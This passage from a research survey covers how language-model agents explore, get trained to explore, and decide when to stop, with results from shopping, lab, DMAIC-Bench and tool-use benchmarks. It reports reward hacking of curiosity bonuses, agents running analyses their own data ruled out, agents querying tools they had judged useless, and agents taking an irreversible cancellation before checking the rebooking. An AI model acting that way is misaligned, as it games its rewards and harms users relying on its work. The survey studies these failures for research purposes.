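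Another test suggests that prominence affects which products an agent buys as well as which it sees. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, the agent looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, the agent looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports a similar preference for early options. When businesses sent competing proposals, agents chose the first one 60–100% of the time, depending on the model.

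### An instruction, a tool and the extra steps

Li and colleagues then tested a long addition to the prompt that instructed the agent to inspect all the options where possible, not to commit to the first acceptable one, and to recheck its choice before buying.

They compared this with a harness that added a fixed list of the user's requirements and preferences, which the agent wrote before browsing, and a tool it could call before buying to check whether its search was complete. To pass the check, the agent had to submit its remaining candidates and either quote text from the page showing how many products there were or go through every numbered page. Missing or conflicting facts about a requirement blocked approval.

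| Condition | 20 smaller tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 11.7% | 0% |
| Instruction to search widely | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| List of requirements only | Not reported | 6.7% |
| Completeness tool only | Not reported | 66.7% |
| List and tool | 66.7% | 80.0% |

The instruction raised the number of steps to 1.9 times the original, and the full harness raised it to 2.3 times. Despite the longer search, the instruction produced only 2 successes in 15 runs on the hardest tasks, compared with 12 for the full harness. The instruction widened the search in those two runs, because the agent could not have found the best product on the first page. Li and colleagues don't report how many pages the agents inspected in the other 13.

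The tool resembles a self-audit checklist with one item, which requires the agent to show that it has searched the whole catalogue. The agent can't do this by rereading its notes about the first page. Li and colleagues also observed that having the tool available could lead the agent to search more widely before calling it.

The comparison slightly favours the harness, because its prompt also explained exactly how to establish that a search was complete, while the ordinary instruction asked for the same result in more general terms. Li and colleagues also designed the harness after studying failures on this benchmark, and tested it mostly on the same shop. In four tasks on their imitation site for holiday lodgings, it took GPT-5.6 Terra from 2 to 6 successful runs out of 12.

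A less capable model may be unable to follow the procedure. Qwen3.5-27B bought the best product in 4.2% of runs with the harness, and in 22.9% after training on examples of the procedure. Agents can also ignore a much simpler instruction. *AgenticShop* (2026) reports that shopping agents often stopped before reaching any product page, although the prompt asked them to return product links.

### Agents that have to use their whole budget

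The shopping agents could stop whenever they liked. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, removed that choice. Their agents had to make a fixed number of queries, so any failure to explore came from where they looked. The three tasks all contained tempting but inferior answers:

- **Curve:** find the highest point of a hidden curve that has several low hills and one tall, narrow peak.
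- **Tree:** find the highest value in a branching tree, where some branches improve early and then level off, while others start low and end high.
- **Logic puzzle:** set 15 variables to true or false so as to satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible. One condition, which depends on four of the variables, counts for two thirds of the score.

For each task, the researchers wrote a short program that explores before it exploits. The program for the curve spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point found. The scores below are averages for 48 queries, where 1 is the best possible.

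| Method | Curve | Tree | Logic puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, best of four shorter runs | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini, one run | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, best of four shorter runs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one run | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of four shorter runs | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one run with four summaries | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
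| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The simple programs beat every model in a single run. On the curve, Qwen2.5-7B tried a few spread-out points and then spent most of its queries around a low hill. A larger query budget did not reliably help. When the budget rose from 36 to 48, GPT-5's score on the curve fell from 0.85 to 0.72, although its scores on the other two tasks improved.

These results may understate what current models can do. Six of the ten configurations used small models, such as GPT-5 nano and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5 itself ran with minimal reasoning. The researchers also designed the traps themselves, so they could choose programs that suited them.

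The best-of-four rows use the same total number of queries, split among four separate runs of 12. In principle, splitting cannot beat the best single run, because one agent could ask all the questions that the four runs ask. It helps when a run tends to settle on whatever it finds early. Let *q*(*x*) be the chance of success with budget *x*. Splitting the budget among *p* runs helps if

1 − (1 − *q*(*x*/*p*))*ᵖ* > *q*(*x*).

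For example, suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with the full budget and 10% with a quarter of it. Four short runs then have a 34% chance of at least one success. A user benefits from this only if they can recognise the best result, which is possible in these tasks because every query is scored.

The summaries are closer to a record kept by the harness. At regular intervals, the harness replaced the history with an organized list of results, which also showed the parts of the curve the agent had not tried. It also asked the agent whether it might be stuck. Scores rose on all three tasks, but JafariRaviz and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B and did not separate the effect of the list from that of removing the history.

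### What an instruction to keep looking changes

Telling agents to keep looking can change what they find, but in most of these tests it lengthened the search more than it improved the result. One likely reason is that agents often already intend to explore. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models chose successive batches of simulated experiments. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with choosing rarer or more unfamiliar experiments. The models mostly picked experiments similar to those already in their input, and removing that history restored exploration. The influence of earlier results could also explain why fresh runs and shortened histories helped on the hidden curve.

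Older models show the same gap between effort and discovery. When Grams and colleagues gave Mistral Large a prompt to explore that didn't mention the task, it collected fewer rewards than with the task-related prompt but left about as much undiscovered.

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested more directly what kind of help works. Their agents had 60 measurements to find a good protein variant in a simulated laboratory. Each measurement was slightly noisy, so an agent could either try a new variant or measure a promising one again. On an artificial set of variants, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75–94% of their measurements to repeat earlier ones, compared with 24–38% for simple programs.

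A running summary of past measurements changed these shares by at most five percentage points, and rewording the prompt also did little. A list of ten untried variants, which a program ranked from the agent's own results, cut the repeats sharply in all three models. On data from a real protein, the list also greatly improved the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, which had tested an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different variants. It made little difference to two other models that already tried plenty of variants.

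For the export job, this suggests that "explore the code thoroughly" is a weak instruction. The harness could instead list the files that use the export function and haven't been opened by the agent.

The agent would still have to open those files and act on what it found. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by placing complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, gpt-oss-120b saw a description of a command that returns the complete solution in 97.5% of runs and called it in 0.5%. Some agents may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating, so these figures could overstate how often agents ignore useful information in ordinary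 work.

Telling the agents to explore before acting raised success on the original benchmarks by an average of about 2.6 percentage points. The best prompt that Engländer and colleagues compared on Terminal-Bench required the agent to investigate every file it discovered before proceeding. Even with that prompt, high reasoning and the simplest set of tools, agents ignored the solution in most runs.

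## Training agents to explore before they act

Besides using prompts and harness records, a developer can train the model itself to explore by rewarding it for what it discovers as well as for the tasks it completes. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models this way and raised their average success rate by about five percentage points over training on tasks alone. However, no one working on such rewards has measured whether the training makes agents less likely to stop a task early.

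### A reward for curiosity

The idea is much older than language models. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) described an agent with an extra component that predicts how the environment will respond to its actions. In the simplest version, the agent earns a reward whenever the prediction is wrong, so it seeks out situations it cannot yet predict. As the predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on.

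Many later methods add such a reward to the ordinary one:

*r*(total) = *r*(task) + λ · *r*(explore).

The exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, can measure prediction error or simple novelty, such as opening a page for the first time. The weight λ sets how much it counts. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, measured the error in a way that ignores anything the agent's actions cannot affect. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, including Atari games, with the bonus as their only reward. The agents did surprisingly well, partly because many games are designed to show players something new as they progress.

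### Earning the bonus without doing the task

Suppose a shopping agent earns a reward of 1 for buying the right laptop and a bonus of 0.1 for each product page it hasn't opened before. If it opens three pages and buys the right laptop, it earns 1.3. If it opens fifteen pages and buys nothing, it earns 1.5. A smaller bonus fixes this example but may be too weak to change the agent's behaviour.

Randomness can also trap an agent rewarded for prediction error. A television showing random images never becomes predictable, so the agent can keep watching it. Schmidhuber anticipated this and proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of error. In a small simulated world with partly random reactions, this reduced prediction error up to ten times faster than random exploration. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) applies a newer form of this reward to the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Its agent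 began to score within 20 million steps, while the comparison methods needed more than 40 million.

Rewarding improvement does not ensure that the new knowledge is useful, though. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) points out that a curious agent could spend its whole lifetime gathering information irrelevant to its task.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that some exploration bonuses can discourage an agent from learning. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, and leaving the display on. The display shows random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. An agent that maximizes a standard reward for surprising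 observations always skips the inspection, because the display keeps generating reward. An agent that maximizes a common bonus for rarely seen observations also skips it if the run lasts at least 64 steps. These results describe perfect maximizers in an example built to expose the problem, so they show which behaviour maximizes the rewards rather than what trained agents usually do.

### Exploration Checkpoint Coverage

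Ye and colleagues use a bonus that pays for a fixed list of discoveries. For each simulated environment, a program reads the simulator's internal state and lists the places an agent can reach, the important objects, and the actions that work on them. Exploration Checkpoint Coverage (ECC) is the share of this list that the agent has discovered. With *M* checkpoints *c*₁ to *c*ₘ and a run τ,

ECC(τ) = (number of checkpoints reached in τ) / *M*.

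Consider a small flat with ten checkpoints:

- **Places:** kitchen, bedroom.
- **Objects:** fridge, mug, drawer, book.
- **Actions:** open the fridge, take the mug, cool the mug in the fridge, open the drawer.

An agent starts in the kitchen, opens the fridge, takes a mug from it and stops. It has covered the kitchen, two objects and two actions, so its ECC is 5/10, or 50%. Opening the fridge again would not raise the score. Cooling the mug would raise it to 60%, and then finding the drawer and the book in the bedroom and opening the drawer would raise it to 100%.

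Each checkpoint counts only once, so an agent cannot raise its score by going in circles or watching random images. It can still earn credit for finding a book that no later task needs. The measure also requires a complete list of what there is to find. A simulator can provide this list, but one is usually unavailable for a real shop or an unfamiliar codebase.

### Training on tasks alone narrows exploration

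Ye and colleagues first tested how well existing models explore. They used three text environments: ALFWorld, a household simulation; ScienceWorld, where agents carry out experiments; and TextCraft, where they gather materials and work out recipes. The agents explored without a task for up to 100 steps, stopping whenever they thought they had seen enough, and wrote a summary of what they had learned. Qwen3-4B then attempted tasks with each summary in its prompt.

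The table averages the three environments. The last column compares Qwen3-4B's success with and without the summary, in percentage points.

| Explorer | Steps before stopping | ECC | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| after training on tasks | 9.3 | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.0 | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| after training on tasks | 31.1 | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 30.9% | −1.7 |
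| GPT-4.1 | 35.7 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on tasks made both Qwen models explore less of their surroundings. Narrow training also made the model in Engländer and colleagues' study better at its usual approach and less likely to try another. They trained one copy only on AppWorld's everyday app tasks and another on more varied terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the first copy succeeded in 44.2% of single attempts, compared with 34.5% for the second. But it used the planted solutions less often (3.7% of runs against 6.3%) and solved fewer tasks when given ten attempts at each (65.8% against 69.0%).

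Ye and colleagues also found that poor exploration can be worse than none. Summaries from the small open models lowered success in all three environments. The researchers suggest that incomplete notes act as noise. However, the drops are small, and ECC does not fully predict them. For example, task training reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage, but its summaries then did less harm.

Opus's summaries clearly helped, but Opus is a much stronger model than Qwen3-4B and may have included good general advice along with its discoveries. Testing a summary that Opus wrote without exploring would have shown how much of the 8.6 points came from exploration.

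### Alternating exploration with tasks

Ye and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B to explore, using a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model makes eight attempts from the same starting point, and each attempt gets a reward *R*. The method compares the rewards within the group:

*A* = (*R* − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those in attempts with a negative *A* less likely. For example, if most attempts cover 40% of the checkpoints and one covers 60%, the model learns to act more as it did in that one. A further term limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

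The training mixes task attempts and exploration attempts at a ratio of five to one. In a task attempt, the agent has a goal and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. In an exploration attempt, it has no goal and its reward is its ECC. Ye and colleagues never add the two rewards together within one attempt, so an agent working on a task gains nothing by leaving it to collect checkpoints.

The trained agent can attempt a task directly or use a procedure called Explore-then-Act:

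1. The agent explores the environment for a set number of steps without knowing the task.
2. It writes a summary of the layout, the objects, and which actions work or fail.
3. The harness gives it the task, with the summary in its prompt.

These are the average success rates across the three environments:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Explore-then-Act | Qwen3-4B, direct | Explore-then-Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
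| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

About half of the improvement over task-only training appears even when the agent attempts the task without exploring first. The rest comes from the exploration phase, which helped only models trained to explore. That phase also gives the agent extra steps in the environment, and Ye and colleagues did not test whether a direct attempt with the same number of extra steps would do as well.

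The effect of exploration training depends on how much of it is mixed with task training. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B's direct success was 84.6% with task training alone, 90.5% with five task attempts per exploration attempt, and 82.7% with three exploration attempts per task attempt. The researchers seem to have chosen the five-to-one ratio using the same ALFWorld scores they report as the main result, so that result may slightly overstate the method's benefit.

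One pair of runs shows how the knowledge helps. The task was to cool a mug in the fridge and put it on the coffee machine. The agent trained to explore had a summary of its own discoveries and finished in seven steps. The task-only agent searched for the mug for a long time, then tried to cool it while away from the fridge. The environment returned "Nothing happens", and the agent repeated the command until it reached the 100-step limit.

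In failed runs, agents trained only on tasks repeated earlier actions 63.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for agents trained on both tasks and exploration. Agents trained on both also coped better when the researchers moved objects, changed which actions were possible or added similar-looking distractors. But when exploration lasted only ten steps, the resulting summary lowered success regardless of which agent had explored.

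### Other exploration rewards for language-model agents

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalize repetition instead of rewarding novelty. The agent loses one fortieth of the reward for success whenever an observation exactly matches an earlier one from the same run. This method requires no list of checkpoints, and an agent can't gain reward by looking at irrelevant things.

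One experiment compared two copies of a small Qwen model trained on ALFWorld, one with the penalty and one without. Both were tested after 100 training steps in rooms that neither had seen. The copy trained with the penalty repeated observations in 36.6% of steps, compared with 61.8% for the other copy, and found the object it needed in 85.9% of runs, compared with 64.8%. Its success rate was also considerably higher. This is good evidence that the penalty helped, because the two copies differed in nothing else, although it comes from one training run of each.

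*What You Think is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests GLANCE, a method that gives an agent a curiosity bonus during training. The agent, a model that sees images, predicts in words what will happen after its next action, and the bonus grows with the mismatch between that prediction and the next image. Adding the bonus to sparse rewards raised the average score on five kinds of task from 0.76 to 0.80. The bonus worked best at a weight of 0.1 to 0.3, while a weight of 0.5 distracted the agent from the task. The bonus also tended to disappear early in training because the component that matched words to images quickly learned superficial patterns. GLANCE resets that component from time to time, which helped, but as a result the agent sometimes gets a bonus for something familiar.

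*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (Tian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measures novelty using the code of web applications. A step counts as new if it makes the application run code that has not run before. The record of which code has run must persist, because otherwise an agent could earn rewards by cycling through the same few pages. A language model explored 86 applications, and the researchers trained a smaller agent on the parts of its runs that led to new code. In ten unfamiliar applications, an average of 20.7 of the smaller agent's 50 steps reached new code, about as many as for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and far more than for two other open agents (8.4 and 5.9). The agents had no tasks to complete, so the experiment did not test whether better exploration improves task performance.

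*ScreenExplorer* (2025) also trains an agent to explore screens, rewarding it for reaching varied states and for outcomes that a separate model fails to predict.

Training does not always need an exploration bonus. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) added 0.1 to the reward when an agent retrieved a set of documents that no other run in the same batch had retrieved. Training on task success alone expanded the range of problems the agent could solve more than training with the bonus did. The comparison is weak because the run with the bonus stopped after 700 of 1,000 steps. However, the untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, which left little for a novelty bonus to add.

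### Does varied behaviour amount to curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that researchers use the word "curiosity" too loosely. A language model in use has fixed weights. Sampling more answers, raising the randomness or searching through many lines of reasoning produces more variety, but doesn't change what the system expects the environment to do. Even varied actions are not enough, because an agent can try many things without learning from the results. They would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

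- **Prediction:** it predicts how the environment will respond to its actions.
- **Updating:** the predictions improve during the run because of what it observes.
- **Acting to learn:** it chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
- **Retention:** the improvement lasts after the observations have left the context window.

A curious agent studying a new material would work out what each of its hypotheses predicts and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them. If it instead generated many hypotheses and tested them in arbitrary order, its behaviour would be varied but not curious. Amayuelas and colleagues cite WorldLLM as a system that meets all four conditions without changing the model's weights. It keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each observation, and seeks out situations where they predict badly.

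Some "curiosity" methods fail the test because they reward unusual text rather than new information about the world. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that a model can increase this kind of reward by writing incoherently.

The interactive methods are harder to classify. Dupty and colleagues' agent makes no explicit predictions, so it does not qualify. GLANCE makes predictions and rewards the agent for seeking out errors in them, but it updates the model only during training. Explore-then-Act comes closer to qualifying, because its agent explores to learn while in use and carries what it learned into a new context in a summary. In one run, the agent tried to examine a book, failed, picked the book up and tried again. It later wrote down the rule that it could only examine objects it was holding. That looks like a revised expectation, but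 Ye and colleagues never asked the agent to predict the result of an action before and after exploring. Amayuelas and colleagues propose this kind of test.

The strongest objection to their view is that a model can learn from its context. An agent that has just read that a drawer is locked will more accurately predict the result of the next attempt to open it, although its weights have not changed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that the agent still chooses its actions to complete the task rather than to learn, and that it loses the knowledge when the context is cleared.

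Their definition is useful for describing what a system does, but an agent can benefit from exploration training without meeting it. For example, a simple penalty for repetition helped Dupty and colleagues' agent find more objects. Updating matters most when the environment contradicts what the agent expects. The task-only agent had clear evidence that its cooling command did not work. More randomness might have produced a different command by luck, but revising its expectation would have given the agent a reason to walk to the fridge.

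### Would exploration training prevent early stopping?

The closest measurement of premature stopping is the number of steps in Ye and colleagues' free exploration, where the agents decided when to stop. After training on tasks, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about 9 steps instead of 50. In one example, a task-only agent looked at a bedroom once and wrote "done", even though it wrote in its summary that it still needed to explore. An agent trained on both task and exploration attempts took 49 steps in the same room and covered 87% of the checkpoints.

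The agent did stop early here, but it had no task. The task-only models always had a goal during training, so they may not have learned how to act without one. When they did have a task, most of the failures Ye and colleagues describe were loops, which are the opposite problem from quitting early.

The other studies cannot settle the question either. Tian and colleagues fixed each session at 50 steps, and the GLANCE experiments measured success. Dupty and colleagues report that their agent averaged 22 steps per run on ALFWorld, compared with 32 for an agent trained with a different method, but shorter runs there mostly reflect faster success. When their agent failed, it was usually still exploring at the step limit.

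The form of the reward could also affect when agents stop, in ways these experiments would miss. If finishing ends the run, a bonus for each new discovery gives the agent a reason to delay finishing, while a penalty for repetition gives it a reason to finish early and avoid losing more points. This matters little when the environment decides that a chore is complete, but a coding agent can call `finish` at any time. A direct test would train agents with and without the exploration reward, give them tasks with a stop action, and count how often they stop with required work unfinished.

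## When an agent should have stopped: DMAIC-Bench

An experiment that only counts how often agents stop with work unfinished would give a perfect score to an agent that never stops. Most of the tests described so far have a similar weakness, because nearly all their tasks have a solution the agent can reach. In real work, an agent sometimes learns halfway through that the next step makes no sense, and should then say so and stop.

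*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on deciding whether to take the next step in a task. The agents took the right route 92% of the time when the evidence allowed the next step, but only 19% of the time when the evidence ruled it out.

### GO and NO-GO decisions

The 97 tasks in DMAIC-Bench imitate quality-improvement projects in industry. DMAIC stands for Define, Measure, Analyze, Improve and Control, the phases of a standard method for such projects. The agent requests data in batches, runs statistical analyses and writes a report for the plant's quality manager. Many analyses have a prerequisite, such as a reliable gauge for measuring parts. The agent should continue if the prerequisite holds (a GO decision) and stop or switch to a different analysis if it fails (a NO-GO decision).

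In one case, a factory inspects circuit boards by eye and must keep its reject rate at or below 2%. Before studying the reject rate, the agent has to check whether the inspectors judge boards reliably. The inspectors fail the first study, so the factory rewrites its criteria and repeats the study.

- **GO version:** the least reliable inspector now agrees with the answer key almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94). The agent should go on to the production records.
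- **NO-GO version:** the kappa is only 0.55, below the required 0.60. Nobody can trust the reject counts, so the agent should stop and recommend checking the boards with an instrument.

GPT-6 Astra handled the GO version correctly. In the NO-GO version, it wrote that the new criteria had not produced a reliable measurement system, but still requested the production records and ran four analyses on them. The other 12 agents also calculated both kappas correctly but continued.

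This was typical. In 272 NO-GO decisions across the benchmark, agents reported the correct disqualifying values before or alongside the decision, but they still took the wrong route in 201 of them.

The 19% figure is harsh, because the scoring program counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the report warns the reader not to rely on it. Astra's report, for example, labeled its result "not a capability certification". Agents were also asked whether the reject rate had held steady and how it compared with the requirement, so an agent that calculated these was partly following instructions. When three experts reviewed the reports behind 60 decisions, they judged 50% of the NO-GO decisions and 75% of the GO decisions correct, a much smaller gap than under the automated scoring. But they also found that agents had acted on invalid evidence at 47% of NO-GO decisions (95% interval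 31–61%).

### Permission to stop

Peng and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions. It told the agent that stopping at a failed prerequisite counts as a complete answer, that continuing past one earns nothing, and that a short report costs nothing. These are the results for five of the 13 models:

| Model | NO-GO, plain | NO-GO, permission | GO, plain | GO, permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
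| GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 79% | 82% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21% | 42% | 79% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21% | 38% | 81% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 23% | 79% | 77% |

Astra improved on NO-GO decisions but made slightly fewer correct decisions overall. A full run contains 52 NO-GO decisions and 248 GO decisions, and Astra got about 29 more NO-GO decisions right but at least 37 more GO decisions wrong. One early stop can count as several GO errors, because the agent never reaches the later decisions. Fable's result is more encouraging, since it stopped correctly far more often with no measurable loss on GO decisions.

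### Stating the rule instead

A follow-up experiment used 16 NO-GO tasks, each paired with a GO task that reaches the same decision with different data. Peng and colleagues chose Astra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the models that had responded most and least to permission, and ran each task three times under five sets of instructions.

One of these did not mention permission but gave the agent a rule not to run an analysis whose precondition had failed, and listed the general preconditions, such as an acceptable measurement system. Another added reminders, in which the agent declared its values and a program reported whether each precondition held. The last column for each model gives the average number of pairs, out of 16, in which the model got both sides right.

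| Instructions | Astra NO-GO | Astra GO | Astra pairs | DeepSeek NO-GO | DeepSeek GO | DeepSeek pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21% | 81% | 2.3 | 19% | 78% | 2.0 |
| Permission | 70% | 70% | 10.0 | 19% | 79% | 1.7 |
| Permission, reworded | 70% | 73% | 10.0 | 28% | 82% | 4.7 |
| Stated rule | 33% | 40% | 6.0 | 44% | 77% | 6.3 |
| Rule and reminders | 47% | 50% | 8.0 | 49% | 81% | 7.0 |

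On these 32 tasks, the rule raised DeepSeek's NO-GO accuracy by 25 points (interval 11 to 42) from a baseline of 19%, and barely changed its GO accuracy. Its baseline NO-GO accuracy on the full benchmark was 23%.

The same rule lowered Astra's GO accuracy by 42 points, and its 12-point gain in NO-GO accuracy could be chance. Peng and colleagues don't explain the difference. I think the rule's wording is broad enough to justify stopping almost anywhere, since real data rarely meet every statistical assumption, but nobody has tested this.

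More specific rules may avoid the problem. Peng and colleagues also built 16 tasks in genetics, where the instructions stated each threshold and what failing it rules out. Astra got 22 of 24 NO-GO decisions and all 102 GO decisions right. These tasks differ from the industrial ones in several other ways, so the results can't be attributed to the wording alone.

### A moved threshold or better discrimination

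Suppose an agent estimates the probability *p* that it should stop, and stops when *p* exceeds a threshold *t*. Lowering *t* makes it stop more often, which helps on NO-GO decisions and hurts on GO decisions. An instruction to keep going probably raises *t*, which has the opposite effect. Neither change makes the agent better at telling the two situations apart. To do that, it would need to estimate *p* more accurately or act on the estimates it already has.

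The right threshold depends on what the mistakes cost. If continuing wrongly costs *W* and stopping wrongly costs *S*, the agent should stop when *pW* > (1 − *p*)*S*, or

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *W*).

An agent about to delete files should therefore stop on weaker evidence than one about to run another search.

Pairing each NO-GO decision with a GO twin can show whether an agent has become better at judging when to stop or just more or less likely to stop. An agent that ignores the evidence and stops with probability *q* gets a NO-GO decision right with probability *q* and its GO twin right with probability 1 − *q*. It gets both right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/4, so it would average no more than four correct pairs out of 16.

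By this standard, permission did more than move Astra's threshold. Astra got 10 pairs right, so it was using the evidence, and the plain instructions had probably kept it from acting on that evidence. Its threshold also moved, which is why it lost GO decisions. DeepSeek's response to the stated rule is closer to pure improvement, although 6.3 pairs out of 16 is still a poor score.

None of these prompts pushed the agent to continue, so they show the trade-off from the other side. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing an exploration drive. Access to a search tool raised models' accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0%, but lowered their accuracy at declining to answer unanswerable ones by 12.8%. More reasoning had the same two effects. The decline of web and tool-use agents after repeated re-checks may be another example.

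### Searching a source the agent has called useless

Statistical prerequisites are technical, so an agent might fail to stop because it doesn't know them well. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents give up on a search tool that returns nothing useful, a decision that needs no expertise. Their agents answered HotpotQA questions by searching ten paragraphs, usually with a limit of eight actions. In some runs, the harness replaced every result with a paragraph about something else. In others, the tool recovered after one to three failures, so giving up at once was also a mistake.

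After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result had been useful. The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. The rest of the time, they mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions and answered one. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

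Giving the agents more information changed when they stopped, but seldom made them base that decision on the evidence. When told it could answer from memory, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures. When the three smallest models were told how many actions they had, they tended not to stop until the last one. Doubling the limit roughly doubled their searches without improving their answers.

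Zhang and colleagues also added a stopping rule to the prompt, telling the agent to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. The models followed it partly or not at all. The researchers then had the harness enforce the rule, so that after five results the agent had judged useless, it could only answer. The table compares the prompted rule with the enforced one when the tool never recovers.

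| Model and condition | Searches, limit of 8 | Searches, limit of 16 | Correct, limit of 8 | Correct, limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, stated limit | 6.8 | 13.4 | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, enforced rule | 2.8 | 2.8 | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stated limit | 7.0 | 14.4 | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, enforced rule | 5.1 | 5.2 | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, stated limit | 5.8 | 12.0 | 20.3% | 18.3% |
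| Qwen3-8B, enforced rule | 5.1 | 5.5 | 15.3% | 16.0% |

The enforced rule raised every model's success rate on a failing tool compared with no help. Claude Sonnet 5, the only model whose unaided stopping partly followed the evidence, rose from 40% to 51%. Some of the gain comes from making agents answer before they run out of actions. A version of the rule that triggered on random signals produced part of the gain, and the real rule beat that version by only 1.1 to 2.9 points on average across all conditions.

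A fixed rule also has its own threshold, which can make agents stop too early. When the tool recovered after exactly five failures, agents under the rule gave up just before it recovered, and success fell by about 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. Answering a quiz question from memory is reasonable, but it is a poor choice for an agent that should report that its source has failed.

### What a test of an anti-stopping prompt has to include

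A fair test needs both tasks where the agent should do more work and tasks where it should stop, with separate results for each. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of everyday tool-use tasks. In each pair, a small change to the request, the tools or the environment turns a task the agent should carry out into one it should decline or ask about. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

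The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks it should carry out and 65.4% of those it should not, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. A prompt against early stopping might help Opus and would more likely harm Gemini, but that harm would not show up in a benchmark made up only of tasks to complete.

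The test also has to check the agent's actions, because a correct final message can come too late. Liu and colleagues describe agents asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. The agents cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and told the user that the rebooking had failed.

An agent should stop when it is blocked, as in the examples above, or when the work is already correct and further changes can only break it. A good test needs both cases. The losses from breaking correct work have to be subtracted from any gain from checking. It also helps to run the same tasks with a larger budget. If the agent stops later but does no better, as the small search agents did, its stopping depends on the budget rather than the state of the work.

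The export job could have three versions. In the original, an agent that has passed its tests still has to write the manual entry. In the second, the order records contain dates such as 03/04, with nothing to show whether the day or the month comes first. The agent can't build a correct filter without knowing this, so it should ask the developer. In the third, an earlier agent has already finished everything, so the agent should confirm this and leave the files alone. An instruction to keep working until the job is done could easily improve the result on the first version and worsen it on the other two.

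## Giving the decision to stop to a separate checker

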